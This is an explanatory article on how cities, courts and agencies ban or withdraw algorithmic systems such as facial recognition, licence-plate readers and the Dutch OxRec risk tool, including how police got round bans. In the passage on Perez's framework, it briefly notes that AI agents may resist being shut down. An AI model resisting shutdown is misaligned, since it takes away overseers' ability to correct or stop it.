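# City bans and withdrawals of algorithms, and what they show about a community's power to shut down AI systems

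## What does it take to stop an algorithm that is already in use?

Police forces, benefit offices and probation services use software to recognise faces, log passing cars, forecast crime and estimate how likely a person is to commit fraud or reoffend. Since 2019, some city councils have banned facial recognition, some police forces have dropped crime forecasting, and courts and governments have ended the use of some algorithms to detect welfare fraud. In 2026, many US cities cancelled contracts for cameras that read licence plates. In Europe, data protection law also lets people contest automated decisions and lets regulators forbid the processing of personal data. These cases are the nearest thing to a precedent for giving a community the legal right to shut down an AI system already in use there.

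Some bans don't require anyone to learn a new way of working. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 40 campaigns against algorithmic systems, cites Somerville, Massachusetts, as a city that banned its employees' use of facial recognition before any was in use. By contrast, the Dutch probation service was already using OxRec, a tool for estimating whether a suspect or convict will reoffend, when it paused the tool on 12 February 2026. OxRec had been a compulsory part of the service's advice to prosecutors and judges. Officers ran it about 44,000 times a year, according to an official press release that Privacy-Web republished.

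The pause followed an investigation by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the Inspectorate reported that the probation service's version of the software had contained errors since its introduction in 2018. It applied the formula for prisoners to everyone else, and vice versa, and gave drug problems the wrong weight. Simulations suggested that if the service had used the tool as intended, about 21 per cent of cases would have fallen into a different risk category, usually a higher one.

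The Inspectorate informed the service's directors in July 2025, and the tool ran for another seven months. When a member of parliament asked why nobody had stopped it sooner, state secretary for justice Van Bruggen (2026) replied in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* that the pause affected the daily work of many officers and that the service first needed new working arrangements to protect the quality of its advice. The service also needed a fallback, a procedure to follow when a system halts. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a memo prepared for the state secretary, describes one in which officers continue to judge the risk of reoffending themselves, with a safeguard such as a colleague checking the result.

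### Four kinds of system

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or camera frame with a database and returns one or more possible matches. San Francisco's code defines facial recognition more broadly to include any automated or semi-automated process that helps to identify or verify a person from the face. The person who acts on a match is usually a police officer looking for a suspect. Retrospective use searches images after an event, and live use scans a camera feed as people walk past. Private property owners want the technology too. Johnson and colleagues describe a Brooklyn landlord who planned to use it to control entry to an apartment complex, against the residents' wishes.

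A licence-plate reader is a camera whose software reads and logs the number plate of every passing car, whether or not the driver is a suspect. Police can search the log to reconstruct where a car has been, or use the reader to stop a car whose plate is on a wanted list. If the software misreads a plate, police can detain the wrong driver. Fortune (2019) reported that San Francisco's 2019 surveillance law requires police to confirm a reader's result with the California Department of Justice before they detain anyone.

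Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. Place-based systems use records of past crimes to suggest areas to patrol, and commanders decide whether to send officers there. Person-based systems produce names or scores. Dutch police used one called RTI-G to estimate who might commit violence, but stopped using it in 2023, according to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023).

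Risk scoring ranks people by an estimated chance of some outcome, such as benefit fraud, and officials typically use the ranking to decide whom to investigate. Dutch probation officers use the same technique, through a tool called OxRec, when they advise the courts. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, a Dutch government entry on the tool, explains how it works. A probation officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions on matters such as age, previous offences, education and social environment. The software adds up a fixed weight for each answer and gives the probability of any new offence and of a violent one, within one year and within two. A two-year probability of 50 per cent or more counts as high risk for offending in general, and the threshold for violent offending is 30 per cent. The officer compares the result with their own judgement and writes a report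 for the client, the prosecutor and the judge.

In all of these systems, a person normally decides what to do with the output, though not always very independently of it. The probation service's training material described OxRec as supporting officers' judgement, not replacing it. But the Inspectorate also found an internal podcast saying that officers' judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin.

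### The legal routes to a stop

The routes differ in who gives the order and in how much the order covers.

- A ban forbids a kind of system, whether or not one is in use when the rule passes. San Francisco's makes it unlawful for city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition, in the text on American Legal Publishing's site.
- A moratorium is a ban with an end date or a condition for lifting it.
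- A public body can cancel a supplier's contract or let it lapse. Pflugerville, Texas, cancelled its contract for the Flock camera system and then passed wider rules on AI and surveillance, as Leh (2026), in *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*, reported.
- The owner can decide to stop, as Oregon's Department of Human Services did with a child-welfare screening tool two weeks after a critical Associated Press story.
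- A court can order a stop, often under law that nobody wrote with algorithms in mind. Courts in Arkansas and Idaho ruled against formulas that allotted care under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes.
- A regulator can forbid use. The US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from facial recognition for five years.
- An individual can object to the use of their own data, or contest an automated decision about them, under European data protection law. The immediate effect is on one person's case.

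Ending the use of a system is a withdrawal, whether the owner chose it or somebody ordered it, and the two can be hard to tell apart. The Dutch probation organisations made the decision on OxRec themselves, but only after an inspectorate had advised them to repair the tool quickly or suspend it. The Inspectorate qualified this advice because it had not studied how a suspension would affect probation work, and the service had warned it of very harmful operational effects. When such effects are disputed, a court or regulator may have the power to order an interim stop while it examines the merits.

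### Who would hold a community shutdown right?

The proposed community shutdown right would give affected people or their local representatives an enforceable power to halt an algorithmic system already in use. No law yet grants a right under that name. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) examined forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. He concludes that no American instrument specific to AI confers the power to halt a system in operation. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something like it, and organisations that use them must suspend use in some circumstances. Perez reads the Act as leaving open who may order a suspension and on what evidence.

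His survey covers rules about AI, so it doesn't show that nobody can stop an algorithm. Several of the stops listed above relied on the authority of contract law, consumer protection law or administrative law. These laws did not give the community as such a power to stop an algorithm, and "community" could mean at least three different holders of that power.

The people affected by an algorithm can push to have it stopped. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut some Medicaid beneficiaries' hours of home care, and Johnson and colleagues recount that one of them wrote in asking the state to turn it off and go back to human assessment. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a court had invalidated it. Affected people have the most direct experience of the harm, but they are few, often scattered, and sometimes unaware that software played any part in what happened to them.

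Residents as a whole are a larger group and could decide by a vote, but most of them may never be affected by a benefits formula, and they may like a system that a minority fears. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in which 60 per cent of Indian respondents supported using facial recognition to identify protesters. A majority vote among those respondents would have approved its use even if the protesters objected.

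The elected council is the most practical holder of the power to shut down an algorithm, since it already controls budgets and can pass local law. Urbana, Illinois, now requires its council's approval for new police technology and databases, according to WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations*. But a council answers to the same majority, and its powers end at the city limits. No Dutch municipality could have switched off OxRec, for example, because it belonged to national probation organisations.

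### Four tests of a credible stop

A stop is credible only if someone has the legal authority to order it, knows that the system exists and what it does, can enforce and verify the stop, and can keep the system off afterwards.

Authority to stop an algorithm is often divided. A San Diego council committee voted in October 2026 to end the city's use of licence-plate readers, but Bowen (2026), in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*, noted that the move needed the full council's approval and that the mayor could veto it. McWhinney (2026), in *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*, reported that the full council voted against the cameras on 16 November. In other cases, nobody may have the authority. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and looked at those that could have been stopped but weren't. For informational,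 economic and social harms, a group that includes biased risk scoring, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but nobody had clear authority to use it. Such coding requires considerable judgement about what might have happened, so the pattern is more useful than any exact proportion.

The public may not know that a system exists, or may not know what is wrong with it. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Even officials may not know what is in use. Aaron Peskin, who sponsored San Francisco's 2019 law, said it was unclear how many city departments were using surveillance and for what purposes, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported. OxRec, by contrast, was never secret, and in 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck published an article warning that it could lead to ethnic profiling. But the swapped formulas were discovered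 only when inspectors examined the program code and its version history, which no outside critic could have done without access.

Restrictions on an algorithm can be enforced only if someone can check compliance. When Dutch police dropped RTI-G, a spokeswoman said it was not clear whether officers were still using it. If the police could not tell, residents probably could not either. San Francisco's 2019 ordinance required departments with approved surveillance technology to report data that let the Board of Supervisors and the public verify compliance with the safeguards. Such reporting takes staff, and a police representative told the board that the department would need two to four more employees to comply with the law.

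The power to have a system switched off does not include the power to keep it off. In its memo on OxRec, the ministry says it aims to bring the tool back once all the improvements are in place, because responsible use makes advice more efficient and consistent. That may well be right if the improvements are good. But the people OxRec scores have no say in whether it returns, and the original order to pause it gives them none. A company that loses one city's contract can also go on selling the same product to other cities, as Johnson and colleagues observed.

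Perez instead divides the problem into the technical means of interrupting a system, the authority to interrupt it, the evidence that justifies doing so, and the question of whose knowledge counts. The technical means matter most for AI agents, which can act across many computers and may resist being shut down. Turning off a city's cameras or a scoring questionnaire is easier than confirming that they have stayed off.

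### Three intervals

How long it takes to stop an algorithm matters as much as whether it is stopped, because the system keeps producing results in the meantime. Johnson and colleagues divide the fall of an algorithm into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. The phases can repeat or occur out of order, so they are hard to time. Three intervals are easier to compare across cases.

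In an invented example, a city's housing office starts scoring tenants for fraud on 1 March 2021. A newspaper reveals the scoring on 1 September 2023, the council orders the office to stop on 1 December 2023, and the software stops running on 1 February 2024. Discovery time, from first use to public knowledge of the system or its harm, is 30 months. Decision time, from public knowledge to a binding decision to stop, is three months. Switch-off time, from that decision to the system's shutdown, is two months. The office scored tenants for 35 months in all. A council vote on the day of the newspaper story would have spared them three months, while a public notice at the start could have spared them most of the rest.

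In real cases, the time taken to decide depends heavily on which piece of knowledge it is measured from. If van Dijck's 2020 article counts as public knowledge of OxRec's possible harm, the decision to pause took more than five years. If the time is measured from 12 February 2026, when the software errors became public, there is no delay to measure, because the ministry's memo of 5 February already records the decision. Neither measure includes the seven months in which the directors knew of the errors and the public did not. At 44,000 uses a year, OxRec would produce roughly 25,000 more risk scores in seven months, though the service had started work on correcting the software by then.

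## What did cities forbid when they banned facial recognition?

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to vote to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. The law grew out of a 2009 error by a licence-plate reader, which misidentified Denise Green's car as stolen. Six police officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The city paid $500,000 to settle the resulting lawsuits and began to re-examine its surveillance policy (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*).

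The Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, approved the bill 8 to 1 on 14 May. VentureBeat (2019) reported that the one opponent, Catherine Stefani, said amendments had not addressed her concerns about public safety. An amended duplicate of the bill passed 10 to 1 on 4 June and took effect on 15 July without the mayor's signature.

### San Francisco's text, clause by clause

The amended law, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), binds city officials, departments, boards and commissions. It doesn't apply to private people or companies, and the ban doesn't cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff can also exempt their investigations and prosecutions. To do so, they must certify in writing that they need a particular technology, and either explain how the law would obstruct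 their work or declare that explaining this would itself obstruct it.

The ban on obtaining, retaining, accessing or using facial recognition also covers any information that comes from it. Otherwise, a detective could ask a neighbouring force to run the search. But a department does not violate the ban if it receives such information without requesting it and logs this in its annual report. Departments may also receive ordinary footage from private cameras.

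In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, a department may use unapproved surveillance technology for up to seven days, and must then report to the Board. This exception probably doesn't cover facial recognition, because the ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter.

The 2019 text let any person sue the city for a court order to end a violation, after giving written notice and 30 days to correct it. A successful plaintiff could recover legal costs, but the law provided no damages. The Board struck out a draft clause that would have made knowingly misusing surveillance technology a misdemeanour.

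Seven months after the first vote, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors loosened the ban. Its amendment, *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), lets departments have devices with built-in facial recognition, such as phones that unlock with a face, if they need the device for other functions, cannot delete the facial recognition and don't use it. It also limits lawsuits to people "affected" by a violation that the city has failed to correct within 30 days. This limit could matter a great deal if courts read "affected" narrowly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that anyone should be able to sue, because it can be extremely difficult to identify the people whose faces the police have searched.

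### Approval rules and the council's recurring decision

The rest of the San Francisco law is a surveillance ordinance, a local law that requires the elected council to approve surveillance technology before a city agency buys or uses it. It covers licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors, crime-forecasting software and many other technologies. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) promotes a model for such laws called Community Control Over Police Surveillance, and one of its lawyers helped draft San Francisco's.

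Under the 2019 procedure, a department that wanted a new technology first wrote an impact report covering its purpose, cost, likely effect on civil liberties, and other governments' experience with it. The city's technology committee then drafted a policy setting out who could use the technology, for what, and how long they could keep the data. After a public hearing, the Board voted on the policy. Its stated standard was to approve only if the benefits outweighed the costs, the policy safeguarded civil rights, and the use would not have a disparate impact on any community.

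A ban covers a whole kind of technology in one decision, while a surveillance ordinance requires the council to decide about each technology separately, and again whenever a department wants to use one for a new purpose or in a new place. San Francisco's departments also had to report every year on how they had used each technology, what it cost, whom they shared data with and what complaints they had received. These reports could prompt the Board to reconsider, but the ordinance didn't schedule a vote on renewal, so supervisors who disliked what they read would have had to amend or repeal the policy themselves.

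A draft of the 2019 law would have forced departments to stop using an existing technology if the Board did not approve a policy for it within 180 days of receiving the policy. The Board removed this provision, which was the closest the bill came to an automatic shutdown, so departments could keep using what they already had until the Board acted.

In March 2024, voters also changed the default for new police technology by passing Proposition E, a ballot measure. Previously, the police could not use a new technology until the Board approved it. Under the code published by American Legal Publishing, they can now use one for up to a year before submitting a policy, and can continue after that unless the Board votes to disapprove it.

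In December 2024, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors reduced the paperwork required by its surveillance technology ordinance. The *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) require a report every two years instead of every year, and the report no longer has to cover annual costs or data sharing. The amendments also require a public update every six months on technologies still awaiting a policy.

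The San Francisco Controller's Office's audit *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025) found that 31 technologies in use when the law passed still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. The city had approved 53 policies by August 2024. The technology committee had received no extra money for the work and had assigned one full-time employee to it. That employee had to use the same process for a device that anonymously counts park visitors as for a drone capable of facial recognition.

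Some annual reports would have been little help to a supervisor deciding whether to stop the use of a technology. In its report on its drones, the Fire Department wrote only, "The technology has been used according to policy." The auditors also found that the district attorney had exempted 26 technologies and the sheriff 22, including facial recognition software in both cases.

The right to sue provided some pressure. Secure Justice, an advocacy group, wrote to the police in June 2023 alleging that they had missed the deadline for submitting policies, and it began legal action in July 2024. But by then the city had been using the technologies for five years under a law meant to open them to public scrutiny.

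### How other cities drew the line

Somerville, Massachusetts, passed the second city ban in June 2019, and Oakland, California, passed the third by a unanimous vote on 16 July, as Local News Matters (2019) reported. All three bans apply only to city government. Oakland's police had asked for a narrower law that would forbid live facial recognition but let them keep using searches through other agencies. The council refused, according to ABC7 News' *Oakland bans city use of facial recognition tech*.

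The bans define facial recognition differently, and the differences could decide a lawsuit. San Francisco's definition covers identifying or verifying a person from their face. EFF, which compared 17 local bans three years after San Francisco's, found that Boston's also covers capturing any information about someone from their facial features. Oakland's extends to software that infers emotions or associations from the head or body. A camera system that inferred a passer-by's mood from their face without identifying them would probably be banned in Boston and Oakland but not in San Francisco.

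Enforcement varies too. Oakland provides damages for people the city subjects to facial recognition. Minneapolis keeps evidence obtained in violation of its ban out of court, Berkeley protects employees who report violations, and Brookline, Massachusetts, disciplines employees who break the rules. Excluding evidence gives detectives a reason to obey even if no victim finds out, and protecting whistleblowers makes it more likely that someone will find out about a violation.

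In December 2020, the New Orleans council voted 6 to 1 for an ordinance that banned facial recognition, predictive policing, software that tracks people by characteristics such as clothing, and devices that imitate phone masts to intercept calls. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reported that the first draft had also contained a ban on licence-plate readers and a full surveillance ordinance, but the council removed both. Without the full ordinance, the council gave up making recurring decisions on other surveillance technologies.

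In September 2020, Portland, Oregon, went further than any earlier city by banning facial recognition in private businesses as well as city government. Businesses may have to pay $1,000 for each day they violate the ban, according to *Portland City Council Passes Strongest Ban on Facial Recognition in US* (Kohne and Kocsis, 2020).

The 2026 bans in New York State are also about shops. In January, the news site Gothamist reported that the supermarket chain Wegmans had put up signs in its New York City stores disclosing that it collected customers' biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the shape of a face). A city law required the signs. The law didn't stop Wegmans from scanning anyone, but people found out about the scanning sooner because of it, and lawmakers elsewhere in the state acted within months.

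On 30 April, Erie County, which includes Buffalo, enacted a ban that is unusually specific about systems already in operation. Copeland and Ryan (2026) explain in *Erie County Becomes First County in New York State to Ban Collection* that a business holding customers' biometric data must notify the county within 30 days and certify within another 30 that it has destroyed the data. After a period to comply, penalties are up to $1,000 a day for continuing violations and $5,000 a day for failing to destroy old data. Banks, government agencies and employers' records of their own staff are exempt.

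Syracuse followed on 18 May with a unanimous vote to ban biometric surveillance in most businesses, again exempting financial institutions. The city relies on private lawsuits rather than an official to enforce the ban, with fines of up to $1,000 per instance. Councillor Corey Williams said the sponsors had compared two earlier laws and found the one that allowed lawsuits more robust than the one with no enforcement mechanism (Willis, 2026, *Syracuse passes law banning biometric surveillance*).

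Onondaga County, which surrounds Syracuse, requires notice instead of banning the technology. Under the Onondaga County Legislature's *Biometric Data Collection Customer Transparency Law* (2026), businesses must tell customers that they use it. Central Current (2026) noted that the county law has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and that only a former mayor's 2020 executive order forbids Syracuse's city government from using facial recognition. The city's police are therefore under a weaker ban than its shops, because a later mayor could cancel that order without a council vote.

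### How many bans?

In *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*, Biometric Update counted roughly 18 cities with bans on police use by the end of 2020, five more in 2021, and no new ones in 2022 or 2023. The 2023 figure is wrong, because the Anchorage Assembly voted 10 to 1 that April to ban city agencies from using facial recognition, as the outlet had itself reported in *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*.

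Anchorage's ban should be counted with the others, despite its exceptions for investigations involving several agencies and for searches for missing children. Other bans have similar exceptions. According to EFF's comparison, five of the 17 bans allow police to use at least some results that another body obtained, and four make an exception for the federal law on missing children.

Adding it gives about 24 local bans on police or government use by April 2023. Erie County and Syracuse bring the total to about 26 as of December 2026. The total includes bans that are no longer in force. New Orleans, for example, reversed its ban on police use in 2022. The total is also likely to be low, because the older tallies stop in 2023. It depends heavily on which bans are included, as EFF's shorter list shows.

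New York City, a much larger jurisdiction, may also ban face scanning by businesses. By August 2026 a bill to do so had the support of the mayor's administration and a majority of the council, according to *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026). In November the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (S.T.O.P.), a campaign group, was still calling for the ban.

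### How many stopped a system in use?

A pre-emptive ban forbids a technology that nobody it covers is using yet, so no withdrawal follows. The Data Justice Lab, a research group at Cardiff University, classed most facial recognition bans as pre-emptive but doubted that some of them really were. That doubt is reasonable, because police can use facial recognition regularly without owning a system. For this reason, the ban described in Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police* also covers requests to the county sheriff. The Daily Cardinal's *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology* (2020) describes a ban that allowed what the police were already doing. WSYR's *Syracuse Lawmakers Propose Facial Recognition Ban* (April 2026), published before Syracuse voted, reported what city officials knew about local use.

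| Place | Use before the ban | Effect of the ban on that use |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Police had stopped testing the technology in 2017 (Las Vegas Review-Journal) | No police system to switch off |
| Oakland | Police owned no software but wanted to keep searches through other agencies (ABC7 News) | Closed that route |
| New Orleans | Detectives sent search requests to the state police (The Lens) | Forbade the requests |
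| Minneapolis | Police had used it in the past (Biometric Update) | Forbade use, including through the sheriff |
| Madison, Wisconsin | Police used it in human-trafficking cases (The Daily Cardinal) | Left that use in place |
| Syracuse | Officials knew of no local business using it (WSYR) | No known system to switch off |

New Orleans is the clearest case of a ban aimed at current use. The city had denied for years that its police used facial recognition. A month before the vote, The Lens revealed that they had access through the FBI and the Louisiana State Police, and emails released that week showed a formal system for sending requests to the state. Even there, the council only ordered its own officers to stop requesting results from systems that other governments kept running.

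These six cases are too few to give a proportion for all 26 bans, and officials do not always know what is in use. The superintendent of the New Orleans police said he had had "no idea" that his own department had access. Still, resistance was strongest where the police stood to lose something from a ban. The Oakland police asked for an exception, the New Orleans police wanted a delay, and the Madison police kept their existing use. In San Francisco, where the police had already given up their trials, Mehrotra found minimal local opposition.

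### Ban early or regulate use?

Supporters of early bans make two arguments, and more accurate software weakens the first but strengthens the second. The first is that the software makes mistakes, and makes more of them with some groups of people. Oakland's council president, Rebecca Kaplan, cited the technology's limitations, the lack of standards for using it, and its potential use to persecute minorities. The second is that accurate facial recognition would end anonymity in public. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, told Mehrotra he was worried "that it'll get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance."

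A city that cannot tell whether a system works also has a good reason not to start using it. Portland's council said it had no infrastructure for evaluating facial recognition, and that no standard certification existed for handling the sensitive data involved. Mistakes are hard to undo as well. Williams, the Syracuse councillor, pointed out that a person can replace a stolen credit card but not a stolen face.

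Police argue that facial recognition produces leads rather than proof of guilt, and that rules can deal with the risks. The New Orleans superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, called it "a tool in the toolbox" and said his officers never relied on it alone to make an arrest. He compared it to publishing a suspect's photograph, which also prompts the public to name innocent people. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, likewise argued that San Francisco should have adopted safeguards instead of a ban.

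Ferguson's comparison is fair about error but leaves out scale. A witness can only recognise people they have seen before, while the FBI's system held about 411 million photographs, according to figures Mehrotra cited in 2019. Ferguson's request for time to write a policy was also hard to accept, because his department had been using the technology without one. Council members Jason Williams and Helena Moreno wanted the ban to come first and to last until the city had a comprehensive policy or the technology had become more reliable and less biased.

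San Francisco's experience also counts against relying on safeguards alone. Its approval process required inventories, impact reports, hearings and audits, and after six years it had still not reached 31 of the technologies it was meant to cover. A ban takes much less work to administer. But it also gives up any help the technology might give in solving serious crimes, which is why Madison's council made its exception for trafficking cases. Oakland's police had proposed a more general compromise that treated live scanning, which affects everyone who walks past a camera, differently from a search after a crime, which starts from one image. That would have protected anonymity in the street better than it protected people from false matches.

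An early ban also avoids the hardest part of a shutdown, taking a tool away from people who use it every day. The Syracuse council voted unanimously against biometric surveillance when no local business was known to use it. In the months before that vote, the council had effectively ended the police department's relationship with the licence-plate reader company Flock Safety, after the department exposed drivers' data to federal immigration agents through the system. But according to Central Current, the council turned to a rival supplier, Axon, rather than take the readers away.

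## Did the facial recognition bans hold?

New Orleans and Virginia reversed their bans in 2022, but outright repeal seems to have been rare. More often, a ban stayed in force while police got facial recognition results from somebody else.

### Searches by other agencies

The best evidence of evasion comes from police records that MacMillan (2024) reviewed for the Washington Post. San Francisco officers asked outside agencies for at least five searches after the 2019 ban, and none produced a match. Two officers sent requests to a fusion centre, an office where several law enforcement agencies share intelligence, and one of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. The officers were looking for suspects in robberies, stabbings and an aggravated assault.

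Austin, Texas, banned facial recognition in June 2020. Its officers later received the results of at least 13 searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Leander subscribed to Clearview AI, a company whose database holds billions of photographs copied from social media and other websites. Austin officers explicitly asked for at least six of the searches. Leander police supplied results in at least seven other cases, though it wasn't clear that anyone had asked. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin detectives shared his name with each other.

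Both totals are minimums. San Francisco's comes from the police department's own report to the Board of Supervisors, and Austin's from public records requests and leaked documents. Either could miss a request that a detective made by phoning a friend in another force. Still, five known requests in about four years is very few for a large city's police, so San Francisco's ban may well have deterred most officers.

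Both departments said they had not authorised the searches. San Francisco's spokesman conceded the requests broke the law, but the department faced no consequences from the city. Austin promised a review. Its council later strengthened the rules, voting unanimously for the TRUST Act in February 2026, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council passes TRUST Act to create framework* (2026) reported. According to City Cast Austin, the act does not allow tools that use facial recognition. On 23 April, the council voted 10 to 0 to add a surveillance ordinance to the city code, according to the council-tracking site Y'ALL, City Hall (2026).

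### What counts as "use"?

A city's police can run a facial recognition search themselves, ask another organization to run one, or accept results they didn't request. A ban on "use" clearly covers only the first, so a ban meant to cover all three must also forbid requesting or receiving results.

Many of the bans have not held. In 2021, The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 of them and found officials in six cities who had said that police could still get facial recognition results from outside sources. Pittsburgh's ban exempts databases and technology operated by other government bodies, and the bans in Boston, Alameda and Madison have similar language. Ricky Burgess, a Pittsburgh council member, told colleagues that his city's ban "does not stop facial recognition" and voted for it under protest.

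Police departments disagreed about whose facial recognition results they could use under the bans. In Massachusetts, Easthampton's police said they could accept results from other agencies but not from businesses, while the police chief in neighbouring Northampton thought both were allowed. Madison's police said officers could use results from businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU rejected the Northampton chief's reading because the city's law forbids spending any resources on facial recognition, including staff time.

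Austin and San Francisco had closed most of this gap. Austin's 2020 resolution covered "information obtained" from the technology, as San Francisco's ban does. This wording made the outside searches much harder to defend once they came to light, but it didn't make them easier to find.

Even under a broadly worded ban, police can get facial recognition results by circulating a bulletin. In 2020, San Francisco police circulated a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion centre, ran it through facial recognition and sent back a name. Its director, Mike Sena, told The Markup that San Francisco's ban did not bind the centre, which runs a face search whenever it receives an identification request. A detective who knows this can get a face search without mentioning facial recognition. San Francisco's law lets police receive results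 they did not request, so whether this is legal depends largely on whether sending the photograph counts as a request.

Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, told MacMillan he had seen evidence that police commonly used bulletins this way. The department's spokesman called the claim an "outlandish conspiracy theory". The police also said several officers had recognised the man in the gun case before the centre replied.

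Police can also identify people without using their faces. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* describes a product called Track that follows people by body size, hair, clothing and accessories, and so falls outside most laws on biometric identification.

### New Orleans from denial to live alerts

New Orleans police had been getting facial recognition results through state and federal agencies since at least 2018, according to The Lens' *City releases dozens of pages of emails on police use*. But in mid-2020, when the council was considering a ban, city officials told council members that the city had no such technology. In early November, the police department admitted that its officers used facial recognition.

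The following week, the city still told the ACLU of Louisiana that the police did "not employ" facial recognition software. A spokesman explained that "employ" had meant owning the software, according to The Lens' *New Orleans Police Department using facial recognition despite years of denial* (2020). The department could not say how often its officers used the technology. The office of Jason Williams, the council member sponsoring the ban, had learned of the practice from a phone call with the police chief shortly before a planned vote.

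The ban passed that December. It covered facial recognition software and information obtained from it, but The Lens reported that the city could still use such evidence if no city official had produced it, requested it or known that someone was generating it.

The New Orleans ban lasted about 19 months. On 21 July 2022, the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request facial recognition when investigating violent crimes. Some accounts give the vote as 5 to 2, but only six of the seven members were present. The city had recorded 145 murders in the first half of the year, far more per head than any other US city, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022).

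Two weeks later, the council added safeguards, including quarterly reports on every request and whether it led to an arrest. The draft had also required a judge's approval for each search. The council dropped that requirement after judges said they did not understand the technology well enough, according to The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022).

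The authorised route was slow because detectives had to exhaust other methods, get a supervisor's permission and send a still image to a state fusion centre. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reported that a federal audit counted 19 requests in 2023, one of which produced a match that helped investigators.

Officers had meanwhile found a faster source. Project NOLA is a private nonprofit organisation that Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, founded in 2009. It has about 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private buildings, and about 200 of them can recognise faces. Lagarde or a colleague adds a wanted person to a watch list, and the software compares the faces of passers-by with it. When the software found a match, an app sent the person's name and location to the phones of officers who had signed up. Lagarde also tracks people on his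 own initiative if he thinks they are involved in serious crime, according to NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?*

Facial recognition alerts had played a part in dozens of arrests in New Orleans since early 2023, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025). At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges. The city's 2022 ordinance limited facial recognition to searches for specific suspects in violent crimes and banned it as a general "surveillance tool". The police included none of these arrests in their mandatory reports to the city council.

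The Post began requesting records in February 2025. In early April, a police captain identified the alerts as a possible legal problem, and on 8 April the police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, told Lagarde to turn them off until she was sure they were lawful. This interim stop came from the head of the department that had been receiving the alerts, not from the council whose rules the department appeared to have broken. The public learned about the system only in May, when the Post published its investigation, so the discovery time was more than two years.

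Days before the story appeared, ten men escaped from the city's jail. State police sent their details to Project NOLA, whose cameras found two of them in under ten minutes, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025). Police arrested one of the two as a result. Kirkpatrick called the escape "the exact reason why facial recognition technology is so critical".

In June, she asked the council to allow real-time alerts. Council members Eugene Green and Oliver Thomas proposed an ordinance that would have let police build a live system or contract with Project NOLA. Police could have used the system to find missing people and to investigate 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching (French, 2025, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*). The proposal banned using it for immigration enforcement, but a state law that took effect on 1 August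 made it a felony for local officials to refuse to cooperate with federal immigration agents. Council member JP Morrell said he would vote no because the state law could defeat that ban. After several postponements, Thomas withdrew the proposal, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*.

Project NOLA and the police kept working together after the pause. In September 2025, Project NOLA cut off the police's remote access to its cameras for an unrelated reason. The department had given homicide footage to a television producer. Project NOLA restored access after Kirkpatrick met Lagarde on 4 November, but the live face alerts stayed off, according to Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended*.

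Officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde that month so his system could find suspects, according to emails described in an ACLU analysis, *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026). Matthew Wollenweber, the security engineer who obtained the emails, filed a complaint. The department dismissed it, saying such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. It had interpreted "employ" similarly five years earlier.

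Lagarde also told NPR that he continued to send police "unsolicited" tips when his cameras spotted someone the police wanted. These tips may be lawful because, according to ASIS International, the 2022 ordinance lets police use facial recognition evidence that someone volunteers. The 2020 ban would probably have barred police from using them, because the police know how Project NOLA produces its tips.

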